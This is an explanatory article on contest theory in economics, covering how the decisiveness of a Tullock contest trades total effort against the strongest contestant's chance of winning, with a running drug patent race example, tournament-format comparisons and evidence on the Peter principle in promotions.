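# The trade-off between total effort and picking the strongest contestant in contest design

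## Contests, strength and decisiveness

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend money, time or labour to win a prize, and the losers do not get back what they spent. Elections, lawsuits, lobbying, promotions, sport and patent races are all examples. In *An Introduction to Contests*, Beviá and Corchón class contests as a way of allocating scarce things, distinct from markets and authority. Much of the theory goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that firms fighting over a monopoly spend most of its profits competing for it. In 1980 he proposed the formula that much of the field still uses to relate spending to the chances of winning.

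Contest design is the study of contests whose rules someone can choose. The rule that matters most here is how reliably greater effort wins. Making effort more decisive usually gives the strongest contestant a better chance. It also tends to increase total effort, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, if the contestants are unequal, total effort falls while the strongest contestant's chances keep improving, so a designer who wants both has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

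The running example is a research race in which two firms are trying to develop the same drug, and the winner gets a patent worth $8 million. Each firm decides once how much to spend on research, without seeing the other's decision. That spending is its effort. A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of the patent, minus the cost of its effort, which it pays whether it wins or loses.

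Strength is whatever advantage a firm has before it spends anything. It may value the patent more because it already has a sales force. Its research may instead cost less or produce more usable results per dollar. The strength ratio, written ω, is the weaker firm's strength divided by the stronger firm's, so it lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means an uneven race. If the patent is worth $8 million to one firm and $4 million to the other, ω is 0.5. If it is worth $8 million to both but every experiment costs the weaker firm twice as much, ω is again 0.5, because the weaker firm's payoff from every choice is double what it was in the first case, so its best choice is the same. An advantage in output per dollar also leads to the same winning chances, but dollars spent and useful work done then differ, and "total effort" could mean either.

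### The Tullock contest success function

A contest success function is the rule that turns the contestants' efforts into each one's probability of winning. For two contestants with efforts x₁ and x₂, Tullock's version is

p₁ = x₁^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r)

where p₁ is the first contestant's chance of winning and the second has the rest. If neither spends anything, each wins with probability one half. With more than two contestants, the denominator adds up everyone's effort raised to the power r.

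The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. Contestant 1's odds of winning are (x₁/x₂)^r to 1. At r = 0, any positive effort counts as 1, so the contest is a coin toss. At r = 1, each contestant's chance equals its share of total effort, as in a raffle where every dollar buys one ticket. Economists call this a lottery contest. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) notes that as r grows without limit, the formula turns into an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort wins for certain and the losers don't get their effort back.

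Suppose the first firm spends $2 million and the second $1 million.

| r | Odds for the bigger spender | Its chance of winning | The smaller spender's chance | Gain in a firm's own chance from 1% more effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 to 1 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.12 points |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.22 points |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.32 points |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0.15 points |

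The bigger spender's chance of winning rises all the way down the table. The last column shows the reward for a little extra spending, which is r × p₁ × p₂ for each extra percent and is the same for both firms. This reward rises until r = 2 but has fallen by more than half at r = 5, where the bigger spender is so far ahead that a little more money from either firm makes less difference. If the two firms had spent equal amounts, the reward would have kept rising in proportion to r. The incentive to work harder therefore depends on how close the contest is as well as on how decisive it is. The table holds efforts fixed, but real firms would change theirs when r changed.

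In Tullock's formula, only the ratio of efforts matters. A firm spending $200 million against $100 million has the same chance of winning as one spending $2 million against $1 million. Other contest success functions depend on the difference in efforts, so a lead of $100 million would count for far more than a lead of $1 million. Jia and colleagues attribute the ratio form's popularity partly to how easy it is to solve.

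### Decisiveness as the absence of luck

Luck is the usual explanation for why the bigger spender sometimes loses. Lazear and Rosen used it to model promotion in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1979, generally cited in its 1981 journal version). In their model, each of two workers produces output equal to their investment in skill plus a random amount, and the one with the higher output wins the larger of two fixed prizes. The worker who invests more therefore wins unless the rival's luck is better by more than the difference in investment. If luck varies little, a small lead in investment is nearly always enough.

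Each worker invests in skill until the marginal cost equals the gap between the prizes times the probability density of the two workers having equal luck. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that density is 1/(2σ√π), so halving σ doubles the marginal return to investment when the prizes are fixed. Lazear and Rosen then let employers reset the prizes, and competing employers respond to a smaller σ by narrowing the gap until investment returns to its efficient level. Claims about how decisiveness affects effort therefore assume a fixed prize.

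Tullock's formula can be derived from the same model if luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Fu and Lu (2007), in *Unifying Contests*, show that if contestants are ranked by r × log(effort) plus a luck term with a Gumbel distribution, the chance of coming top is exactly Tullock's ratio. The Gumbel is a lopsided bell curve used for the largest of many random draws. Dividing everything by r does not change the ranking and gives log(effort) plus luck divided by r. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, therefore describe r as the inverse scale of the noise. For the two firms above, the lead in log effort is 0.69. The standard deviation of each firm's luck is 1.28 at r = 1, nearly twice the lead, and 0.26 at r = 5.

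*Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) describes a research race in which effort buys independent attempts at a problem and the firm with the best single attempt wins. This is a lottery contest if attempts are proportional to spending: a firm that makes two attempts against a rival's one wins two times in three, because each of the three attempts is equally likely to be the best. If spending x buys x^r attempts instead, the result is Tullock's formula with decisiveness r, and an r above 1 means that doubling the budget more than doubles the number of attempts. In a patent race, the first firm to succeed wins, and spending sets the rate at which discoveries arrive. Jia and colleagues report a proof by the economists Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe that such a race is also equivalent to a Tullock contest, but only if r is at most 1, discounting of the future is negligible and the prize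 is not too large. On this account, a patent race without increasing returns to research spending is no more decisive than a lottery.

The luck interpretation needs two qualifications. First, a higher variance of luck does not always lower effort. Drugov and Ryvkin compare two distributions of luck for identical contestants, one with three times the variance of the other. Both produce the same effort in contests of two or three, but with four or more, the higher-variance distribution produces more. In their model, effort always falls when a change leaves every pair of percentiles of luck at least as far apart as before, and some pairs further apart. Lowering r does this, so within Tullock's family more noise does mean less effort. Second, a single r assumes that luck affects every contestant in the same way. If one firm's approach is a long shot and the other's is routine, a single r cannot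 describe the contest, and Kirkegaard shows that some standard results about favourites and underdogs then need extra conditions.

The literature has many names for decisiveness. Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, calls it accuracy and lists "decisiveness parameter" and "discriminatory power" as alternatives. The "meritocracy" in the title of *The Limits of Meritocracy* is the same property, and "noise" is its opposite. An all-pay auction is called "perfectly discriminating" and any contest with some luck in it "imperfectly discriminating", where discriminating means telling high effort from low.

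Designers can often change r without changing the prize or favouring any contestant. Sahm's examples include the number of jurors in a trial, technical limits in motor racing and the tie-breaking rules of football. In 2000 the table tennis federation replaced the 38 mm ball with a 40 mm one, which slowed the game and, in Sahm's interpretation, reduced the role of luck.

### Equilibrium, pure and mixed

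Economists predict the two firms' spending with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose the firms are equally strong and the race is a lottery contest. If one firm spends $2 million, the other can expect a profit of $1.67 million by spending $1 million, $2 million by spending $2 million, and $1.8 million by spending $3 million. Its best reply is to spend $2 million, and since the firms are alike, each spends $2 million in equilibrium. Together they spend half the value of the patent. If both had spent nothing, each would have had the same even chance of winning and an expected profit of $4 million instead of $2 million.

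*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) describes a laboratory test of this case by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, with a prize of $8 and an equilibrium effort of $2. Their subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount, as did subjects in 28 of the 30 lottery-contest experiments that Sheremeta reviewed. The median overspend was 72 percent. Confusion is part of the reason. With four players and a prize of 120, where the equilibrium is 22.5, subjects who had 60 to spend averaged 29.3 and subjects who had only 40 averaged 21.0, roughly as one would expect if some of them were choosing at random. Some people also like winning for its own sake, and in another experiment more than 40 percent of subjects paid to compete for a prize of zero. In experiments on Lazear-Rosen tournaments, average effort is much closer to the theory. Equilibrium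 probably predicts the direction in which effort moves when the rules change better than it predicts the amount people spend.

In the lottery contest, each firm chooses one definite amount to spend, which game theorists call a pure strategy. When two equally strong firms compete for a patent worth V, each spends rV/4 in equilibrium, so spending rises with decisiveness, r. If the patent is worth $8 million, each firm spends $1 million at r = 0.5, $2 million at r = 1 and $4 million at r = 2. At r = 3, the formula would have each firm spend $6 million for an even chance at $8 million, an expected loss of $2 million, and either firm would do better by spending nothing. The formula therefore holds only up to r = 2, and above that no pair of definite amounts is an equilibrium.

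The all-pay auction shows why. If a rival spends $3 million, a firm's best reply is to spend a dollar more. The rival's best reply is to add another dollar, and so on up to $8 million, where the firm that is behind does better to spend nothing. The leader should then cut back to almost nothing, and the bidding starts again. A mixed strategy breaks this cycle. Each firm picks its effort at random according to fixed probabilities, so its rival has no definite figure to beat. If the two firms are equal, each draws its spending evenly from between zero and $8 million. Against such a draw, a rival that spends $3 million has a three in eight chance of winning, so its expected winnings are $3 million and its expected profit is zero. Every other amount up to $8 million also yields zero, so neither firm has any reason to change its strategy. The firms don't have to randomize literally, as long as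 each firm's budget is unpredictable to the other.

When firms are unequal, pure-strategy equilibria stop existing at a lower r. Sahm, drawing on proofs by Christian Ewerhart, places this limit between 1 and 2, and it is lower the more unequal the firms are. In the half-mixed equilibrium between that limit and 2, the stronger firm spends a definite amount, while the weaker one randomises between spending a definite amount and dropping out. Above 2, every equilibrium has the same average efforts and winning chances as the all-pay auction. Raising r from 2 to 5 therefore changes the winning chances a lot if efforts stay at $2 million and $1 million, as in the table, but changes neither average efforts nor winning chances once firms adjust.

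### What a designer may want

The designer might be an employer, a sports federation or a government agency offering a research prize. Many designers want to maximise total effort, the sum of all contestants' efforts. An employer who runs a promotion contest also benefits from the work of the people who aren't promoted. In an example from Sahm, the organiser of a qualifying tournament wants hard-fought matches because they attract spectators and sponsors.

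That organiser also wants the best athlete to qualify, which is a separate goal. Effort ends with the contest, but the winner may go on to run the company or represent the country. The simplest measure of success at this goal is the probability that the strongest contestant wins.

Other designers want effort to be low. Tullock studied firms lobbying for privileges. Their spending produces nothing useful to anyone else, so a government concerned with the general welfare would want less of it. Research is harder to classify. Sheremeta notes that extra spending in a patent race can benefit people outside it, so spending that is wasteful for the firms may still be good for society. Effort is lowest when r = 0, because the winner is then chosen at random, regardless of effort or ability. A political party choosing a candidate, another of Sahm's examples, wants an able winner but also wants its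 contenders to save money for the general election. The party faces no trade-off if more decisive rules both select the better candidate and reduce the contenders' spending.

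## What counts as picking the strongest contestant

The chance that the strongest contestant wins is a simple measure of selection, but it ignores who wins the rest of the time. Ryvkin and Ortmann call this chance the predictive power of a contest in *Three Prominent Tournament Formats* (2006, usually cited in its 2008 journal version). A designer might care instead about the winner's expected ability, which is the average of the contestants' abilities weighted by their chances of winning, or about the winner's expected rank, where the strongest contestant has rank 1, the next strongest rank 2, and so on.

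With two contestants, the three measures always agree, since anything that helps the stronger one improves all of them. They can disagree when there are three contestants. Suppose three firms with abilities of 10, 9.9 and 2 compete for the drug patent.

| How the winner emerges | Chances of the 10, 9.9 and 2 firms | Predictive power | Expected ability | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split between the top two | 50%, 50%, 0% | 50% | 9.95 | 1.50 |
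| Best or worst, never the middle | 70%, 0%, 30% | 70% | 7.60 | 1.60 |
| Lottery contest | 46%, 45%, 9% | 46% | 9.22 | 1.63 |
| Lottery contest without the 9.9 firm | 83%, 0%, 17% | 83% | 8.67 | 1.33 |

The 70/0/30 rule has more predictive power than the even split, but its winner is much worse on average. The lottery rows assume that every firm spends the same amount and that ability multiplies what the spending produces. Barring the firm with an ability of 9.9 from the lottery nearly doubles the best firm's chance of winning and improves the winner's expected rank. But it also lowers the winner's expected ability, because some of the barred firm's wins go to the firm with an ability of 2.

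The choice of measure also affects how decisive the contest should be, because a designer who cares about the winner's expected ability can settle for a much lower r than one who cares only about predictive power. If the three firms keep spending equal amounts and r rises from 1 to 5, the best firm still wins only 51% of the time, but the winner's expected ability is already 9.95. Raising the best firm's chance to 90% would take an r of about 219 and add only 0.04 to expected ability.

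Ryvkin and Ortmann assume that the organiser gains a fixed amount if the best player wins and nothing otherwise. They call this a serious restriction, but defend it for cases where the best player is far ahead of the rest or where only first place counts, such as innovation races. The winner's expected ability makes more sense as a measure when the runner-up would do nearly as well. The winner's expected rank is useful when people can put contestants in order but can't measure how far apart their abilities are. But if three contestants have abilities of 10, 9.9 and 2, it treats the two gaps as equal.

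### Selection when nobody chooses effort

In Ryvkin and Ortmann's model, a player's performance is the player's ability plus normally distributed luck. Players don't choose how hard to try, unlike in Lazear and Rosen's model. Ryvkin and Ortmann argue that a large enough prize makes everyone try as hard as they can, as at the Olympics. This is plausible for an Olympic final, but less so for a firm that can save millions by spending less. Their results show how well a contest detects ability when everyone tries equally hard. They don't account for the possibility that weak contestants give up or strong ones relax.

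The comparison covers three formats. In a single contest, everyone performs once and the best performance wins. In an elimination tournament, players meet in pairs and the loser of each match goes out, until one player is left. In a round robin, everyone plays everyone else and the player with the most wins comes first, with a random draw to settle ties. Luck is drawn afresh for each match.

If each of two players has luck with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between their luck has a standard deviation of σ√2. A lead in ability of 1 when σ is 1 therefore gives the stronger player a 76% chance of winning. For a larger single contest, Ryvkin and Ortmann calculate the best player's chance of winning by taking each possible performance by that player, multiplying together the chances that each rival falls below it, and averaging the results over all those performances. They simulate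 the larger elimination and round-robin tournaments.

The players' abilities come from a uniform, a normal or a Pareto distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the Pareto distribution, most players are close to the minimum and a few are far above everyone else. The table gives predictive power when luck varies as much as ability (σ = 1).

| Abilities | Format | 4 players | 8 players | 16 players | 128 players |
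|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Single contest | 58% | 42% | 28% | 6% |
| Uniform | Elimination | 60% | 45% | 31% | 8% |
| Uniform | Round robin | 59% | 49% | 40% | 19% |
| Normal | Single contest | 58% | 46% | 37% | 22% |
| Normal | Elimination | 60% | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| Normal | Round robin | 60% | 55% | 55% | 68% |
| Pareto | Single contest | 50% | 46% | 48% | 69% |
| Pareto | Elimination | 51% | 49% | 54% | 73% |
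| Pareto | Round robin | 51% | 56% | 68% | 85% |

Adding players makes the best player less likely to win because there are more rivals who might get lucky. But it also changes how far ahead the best player tends to be. With uniform abilities, the best player's average lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.69 among 4 players to 0.03 among 128, so both effects reduce the best player's chance of winning. With normal abilities, the lead falls from 0.73 to about 0.35. With Pareto abilities, it grows from 0.82 to 2.7, and in a large enough field this outweighs the extra chances of an upset. Small Pareto fields have low predictive power despite the large average lead, because a few very large leads pull up the average and most fields of four are close.

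The round robin behaves differently because a player can lose a match and still come first. As the field grows, the strong rivals who might beat the best player also take more points from one another. With normally distributed abilities, this is enough to make predictive power rise again in large fields, which doesn't happen in the other two formats.

Luck has a more predictable effect. As σ approaches zero, the best player almost always wins, and as σ grows without limit, each of N players wins with probability 1/N. Between these extremes, more luck lowers predictive power in all of Ryvkin and Ortmann's single contests and elimination tournaments. The round robin is again the exception. When abilities are normally distributed and the field exceeds some size above 128 players, more luck helps the best player over some range of σ, because the other top players upset one another even more often.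 For a single contest like the drug race, their results support the view that less decisive rules reduce the strongest contestant's chance of winning if effort stays fixed.

Better selection usually takes more matches or more stages. With 16 players and normally distributed abilities, an elimination tournament raises predictive power from 37% to 42% but takes four stages instead of one. The tournament is worth holding only if each extra stage costs less than about 1.7% of the value of finding the best player. A round robin raises predictive power to 55%, but takes 120 matches instead of 15. Some formats select better with the same number of matches. Sziklai, Biró and Csató also held effort fixed when they simulated 32-player tournaments in *The efficacy of tournament designs*. The most accurate format was the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar records and eliminates nobody. Its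 advantage was greatest in ranking the whole field, which matters to an organiser with several places to fill. Having each pair play three times in every round of a knockout was a poor use of matches.

### Large fields and lucky winners

*The selection efficiency of tournaments* (Ryvkin, 2010) studied the same three formats under different ability distributions, numbers of players and levels of noise. According to Sziklai and colleagues, it used the winner's expected ability and expected rank as measures alongside predictive power. The difference between these measures matters most when the number of players changes.

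In the single contest with normally distributed abilities and σ = 1, ability accounts for half of the variation in performance, so a player who performs 2 above average has an expected ability 1 above average. The winner's expected ability is 0.73 standard deviations above the mean with 4 players, 1.25 with 16 and 1.83 with 128. Predictive power falls from 58% with 4 players to 22% with 128. The best player usually loses the large contest, but there are so many good players that the winner is still much better on average than the winner of the small contest. An employer who can recruit more applicants would want the larger field, despite its lower predictive power.

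*Hierarchies and Promotions in Political Institutions* (2025) also finds, in a model of promotion with effort, that adding contestants always raises the winner's expected ability, though it can make each contestant try less hard. Nobody in the model knows their own ability in advance, so everyone makes the same effort, and differences in performance come from ability and luck. When contestants do know who is stronger, as in the drug race, their efforts can differ and the argument is harder to apply.

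The result also depends on how luck is distributed. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms, each with a skill of either 0 or 1. A firm's performance was its skill plus an amount of luck that stayed fixed for its lifetime. Each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing tenth. When luck followed a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a distribution with many more extreme values (Student's t with one degree of freedom), the share rose at first and then fell back to about half, the same as among new entrants. This happened because only firms with extreme performance survived that long, and performance that extreme was nearly all luck.

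Winning a very large contest also takes an extreme performance, so with luck of this kind, adding contestants should eventually lower the winner's expected ability. When Denrell and colleagues gave each firm new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising under both distributions. Several independent tests protect well against a freak result, but a patent race may provide only one test.

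### Strength in the contest and fitness for what follows

All three measures are based on the assumption that the designer wants the strongest contestant. That is true of a race whose only purpose is to find the fastest runner. But the firm that is best at discovering a drug may not be the best at manufacturing it, and a good salesperson may be a poor manager.

How much this matters depends on the correlation between strength in the contest and fitness for what comes afterwards. If both are normally distributed and luck in the contest is unrelated to fitness, the winner's expected fitness is the correlation times the winner's expected strength, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. In the 16-player contest above, the winner's expected strength is 1.25. A correlation of 0.3 gives an expected fitness of 0.37, and a correlation of −0.3 gives −0.37, which is worse than choosing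 at random. When the correlation is negative, making the contest more accurate lowers the winner's expected fitness.

In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Benson, Li and Shue found a negative relationship of this kind in sales. The Peter principle, from a satirical 1969 book by Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull, is the idea that organisations promote people for being good at their current job until they reach one they are bad at. Their data covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. Doubling a worker's sales relative to colleagues raised the monthly chance of promotion by 32%, from a base of 0.23%. Being the top seller on a team added another 0.66 percentage points.

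The study measured managers' quality by how the same worker's sales changed under different managers, after allowing for the worker's tenure and conditions at the firm that month. Subordinates sold 6.1% less under managers who had sold twice as much before their promotion. The comparison could be misleading, though, because a firm that promotes a weak seller may have seen a special talent for management in that person.

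Benson and colleagues tried to isolate borderline promotions by looking at workers who became managers only because their firm was promoting a lot of people that month. When these managers came from the top third of sellers, their subordinates sold about 40% less than under an average manager. When they came from the bottom third, their subordinates sold about 85% more, though this estimate is very imprecise. The difference across the three groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). If the firms had been promoting purely for management ability, borderline candidates should have been about equally good managers whatever their sales.

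Benson and colleagues then estimated that if firms had promoted the person on each team with the best predicted management ability, subordinates' sales would have been about 30% higher than under the managers the firms actually chose. Even choosing at random from the same teams would have done slightly better than the firms did. The firms might not have gained the full 30%, because salespeople might have worked less hard if high sales no longer led to promotion. Benson and colleagues treat 30% as the minimum this incentive would have to be worth to justify the firms' choices.

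Some of the firms seem to have made that trade-off. They gave sales less weight in promotions when managers had larger teams, where a bad manager does more damage, and when commissions and bonuses made up more of workers' pay, so that promotion mattered less as an incentive. The main result was, if anything, slightly stronger for managers who moved to a different team, so a lucky streak on the worker's old team can't explain it. But Benson and colleagues couldn't observe profit margins, and former top sellers may have helped their firms in ways that don't show up in subordinates' sales.

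Evidence is mixed on whether strong performers make bad managers. *A Bright Side of Peter-Principle Promotions* (Dur, Morita and Sogo, 2026) cites a laboratory study that agrees with Benson and colleagues, but also a systematic review by Schleu and Hüffmeier, which found no clear pattern: the relationship between performance before promotion and performance as a manager was positive in some cases, negative in others and absent in the rest. Dur and colleagues suggest one reason why it might be positive. In their model, managers overestimate how similar other people are to themselves, so a former star expects a lot from subordinates. Some workers dislike falling short of their manager's expectations, so they work harder. An organisation may therefore benefit from promoting a star with mediocre management skills, even if promotion has no value as an incentive.

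The best choice of winner can also depend on what the losers do afterwards. Miyashita (2026), in *Promotion Tournaments and the Selection of Low-Ability Managers*, models two workers of different ability who compete for a manager's job. The loser becomes the winner's subordinate, and they work on a project whose success depends on both their efforts. When the efforts are complements, meaning that each person's work is more productive if the other works harder, promoting the less able worker can make success more likely, because the abler subordinate makes up for the manager's lower ability. When the efforts are substitutes, meaning that one person's work can replace the other's, the abler worker should get the job. Predictive power would therefore be the wrong target when efforts are complements, even if the same ability matters in both jobs. The drug race is different because the losing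 firm doesn't normally go to work for the winner.

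## How decisiveness changes total effort and the strongest contestant's chances

The players in Ryvkin and Ortmann's tournaments always tried their hardest, but firms in a drug race choose how much to spend depending on the rules. Economists have fully worked out the effects of decisiveness, r, for two unequal firms that know each other's strength. Total effort always peaks at some r below 2, while the stronger firm's chance of winning keeps rising until r reaches 2.

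### Spending when both firms compete

Suppose the patent is worth $8 million to the stronger firm and $4 million to the weaker one, so ω is 0.5. The algebra is simpler if we measure all amounts as shares of the stronger firm's prize, which makes the two prizes 1 and ω.

As before, a firm that spends 1% more raises its chance of winning by r × p₁ × p₂ percentage points. The stronger firm gains that much of a prize of 1, and the weaker firm gains that much of a prize of ω. The cost is 1% of whatever the firm was already spending. Each firm keeps adding to its budget until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which gives

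x₁ = r p₁ p₂  and  x₂ = ω r p₁ p₂

The weaker firm spends ω times as much as the stronger one, whatever r is. Putting this ratio into Tullock's formula gives the stronger firm's chance of winning, and adding the two budgets gives total effort, R:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + ω^r)

R = (1 + ω) r p₁ p₂ = r ω^r (1 + ω) / (1 + ω^r)²

Raising r always improves the stronger firm's chance of winning, because the ratio of budgets stays fixed. In the example, the stronger firm outspends its rival two to one at every r in this range, and that lead matters more in a more decisive contest. The effect on total effort is harder to predict, because a higher r also makes the firms' chances more unequal, which shrinks the product p₁p₂.

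Wang (2010), in *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, derives the same formulas for contestants who differ in their costs of effort instead.

### When the weaker firm starts staying out

These formulas only hold while the weaker firm expects a profit. Its expected winnings are ωp₂ and its spending is ωrp₁p₂, so its profit is ωp₂(1 − rp₁). This reaches zero when r = 1/p₁, which is the same as

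r̄ = 1 + ω^r̄

This threshold, r̄, is the upper limit for pure-strategy equilibria. It has to be found numerically, and for ω = 0.5 it is about 1.38.

Just above r̄, the weaker firm would lose money if it always competed. But if it always stayed out, the stronger firm would cut its budget to almost nothing, and competing would be profitable again. So in the half-mixed equilibrium, the weaker firm competes only some of the time. At r = 1.6, for instance, the stronger firm always spends $2.06 million, while the weaker firm spends $1.5 million with probability 69% and otherwise spends nothing. When the weaker firm competes, it wins 37.5% of the time, just enough to break even.

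Wang found the general formulas for this range. In the notation used here, the weaker firm competes with probability ω(r − 1)^(−1/r) and wins (r − 1)/r of the times it competes. Its overall chance is the product of the two, which falls as r rises. Since the weaker firm breaks even, its average spending equals its expected winnings, ω(1 − p₁). The stronger firm's spending works out at 1 − p₁. Total effort is then

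R = (1 + ω)(1 − p₁)

From r̄ onwards, each extra percentage point on the stronger firm's chance of winning reduces total effort by a constant 1 + ω percent of the prize, or $120,000 in the example. A designer willing to give up more than that for each extra point should raise r to 2, and one willing to give up only less should stop at 1.38.

The line ends at the all-pay auction. The weaker firm would never spend more than $4 million, so the stronger firm could win for certain by spending $4 million and keep a profit of $4 million. In equilibrium it earns that same profit on average by drawing its budget evenly from between zero and $4 million. The weaker firm stays out half the time and otherwise draws from the same range. When both compete, each is equally likely to spend more, so the weaker firm wins a quarter of the time. In general,

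p₁ = 1 − ω/2  and  R = ω(1 + ω)/2

The table follows the race from a coin toss to an all-pay auction.

| r (ω = 0.5) | Stronger firm's chance | Stronger firm's average spending | Weaker firm's average spending | Total effort | Total as a share of the $8m prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | $0 | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | $0.97m | $0.49m | $1.46m | 0.182 |
| 1 | 66.7% | $1.78m | $0.89m | $2.67m | 0.333 |
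| 1.18 | 69.3% | $2.00m | $1.00m | $3.00m | 0.375 |
| 1.38 (peak) | 72.3% | $2.22m | $1.11m | $3.33m | 0.416 |
| 1.6 | 74.2% | $2.06m | $1.03m | $3.10m | 0.387 |
| 2 or more | 75.0% | $2.00m | $1.00m | $3.00m | 0.375 |

Most of the improvement in selection comes before greater decisiveness starts to reduce total effort. The stronger firm's chance of winning rises by 22 percentage points up to the effort peak and by less than 3 points after it. Even in a fully decisive contest, its chance of winning is no higher than 75%, because the weaker firm sometimes spends more.

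Several papers contributed to this result. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, established when a unique pure-strategy equilibrium exists, and Nti (2004), in *Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations*, looked for the contest that produces the most effort. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, showed that the all-pay outcome is an equilibrium of many other contests if the chance of winning responds strongly enough to effort. Wang found the half-mixed equilibrium that joins the two ranges, but couldn't rule out other mixed equilibria with different levels of effort. Ewerhart (2017), in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests*, then ruled these out by proving that the equilibrium is unique for every r up to 2. Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, later showed that the two-player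 contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies.

Sahm's *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* shows that, for any two unequal contestants, total effort rises to a single peak and then falls as r increases. The peak always comes at or before r̄, and it comes earlier the more unequal the contestants are. The stronger contestant's chance of winning is highest whenever r is 2 or more.

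### A larger conflict in uneven races

With ω = 0.5, total effort stops rising because the weaker firm starts to stay out. In a more uneven race it stops rising sooner, while both firms are still competing all the time. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives the condition

1 + ω^r + (1 − ω^r) ln(ω^r) = 0

The condition for peak effort depends on ω and r only through ω^r, and its solution is ω^r ≈ 0.214. The stronger firm's odds are then 4.68 to 1, so in any sufficiently uneven race, effort peaks when that firm has an 82.4% chance of winning. The more unequal the firms, the lower the r that produces those odds. Sahm calculates that effort peaks this way when ω is below about 0.28. Above that, the weaker firm reaches its break-even point first.

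Suppose the patent is still worth $8 million to the stronger firm but only $1.6 million to the weaker one, so ω is 0.2.

| r (ω = 0.2) | Stronger firm's chance | Total effort | Total as a share of the $8m prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | $1.02m | 0.128 |
| 0.96 (peak) | 82.4% | $1.34m | 0.167 |
| 1 | 83.3% | $1.33m | 0.167 |
| 1.16 (r̄) | 86.5% | $1.29m | 0.162 |
| 1.6 | 89.7% | $0.99m | 0.124 |
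| 2 or more | 90.0% | $0.96m | 0.120 |

Here a lottery contest is slightly past the peak. Going from the peak to an all-pay auction raises the stronger firm's chance by nearly 8 percentage points but reduces total effort by 28%. When ω was 0.5, the same change raised the firm's chance by less than 3 points and reduced total effort by 10%. The next table shows this comparison for a wider range of races, all with the stronger firm valuing the patent at $8 million.

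| ω | r at the effort peak | Chance and total effort at the peak | Chance and total effort in an all-pay auction | Effort lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.83 | 54.8%, $6.87m | 55.0%, $6.84m | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 72.3%, $3.33m | 75.0%, $3.00m | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 82.4%, $1.34m | 90.0%, $0.96m | 28% |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 82.4%, $0.63m | 97.5%, $0.21m | 67% |

When the firms are nearly equal, a designer who wants a lot of effort can make the contest fully decisive with almost no reduction in the stronger firm's chance of winning. The trade-off is serious only when one firm is several times stronger than the other, and the stronger firm is then likely to win under any rule that gives effort much weight.

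Whether a reform involves the trade-off also depends on where it starts. Total effort is ω/(1 + ω) in a lottery contest and ω(1 + ω)/2 in an all-pay auction, so the all-pay auction produces more effort whenever ω is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A designer choosing between only these two rules faces no trade-off at ω = 0.5, since the all-pay auction produces more effort and gives the strongest contestant a better chance of winning. At ω = 0.2, the all-pay auction still gives the strongest contestant a better chance, but the lottery produces more effort.

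Wang uses the model to explain some rules in sport that seem to add luck on purpose. In 2000 the table tennis federation shortened games from 21 points to 11. Wang suggests that China was so dominant that other teams had little reason to try, and that shorter games, by making upsets more likely, would lead them to train harder and force the Chinese team to do the same. He suggests a similar reason for football's move from replays to penalty shoot-outs in 1976. He gives no figures for training before and after either change, and both have other possible explanations, such as television schedules. The model's prediction can be tested, however, since adding luck should raise effort in sports with a dominant side and lower it where the sides are close.

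The peak can move if the designer cares only about the winner's work, as when a city holds an architectural competition and builds a single design. Sahm shows that the winner's expected effort also rises to a single peak and then falls. Since the stronger contestant wins more often, this measure gives that contestant's effort more weight, and the best r is at least as high as the one that maximises total effort. For ω = 0.2, the best r is about 1.07 instead of 0.96. The difference disappears when ω is above 0.28, because r̄ then maximises both.

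### An able winner at little cost

In *Heterogeneity, leveling the playing field, and affirmative action in contests*, Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee (2022) generally assume that the designer wants to maximize effort, but they call that goal highly questionable when the effort consists of corruption or waste. For example, a government that regards lobbying for a licence as waste wants an able winner and little spending on lobbying.

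For this government, the fall in effort past the peak is a benefit. At ω = 0.5, an all-pay auction and a contest with r = 1.18 both produce $3 million of spending, but the stronger firm wins 75% of the time in the auction and 69% in the contest. Every r between 1.18 and 2 leads to more spending than the all-pay auction and a lower chance that the stronger firm wins. At ω = 0.2, this range widens to 0.46 to 2. At r = 0.46, spending is the same as in the all-pay auction, but the stronger firm wins 68% of the time instead of 90%. A lottery contest falls inside this range, so a government that replaces an all-pay auction with a lottery to reduce spending would instead increase it, and the stronger firm would win less often.

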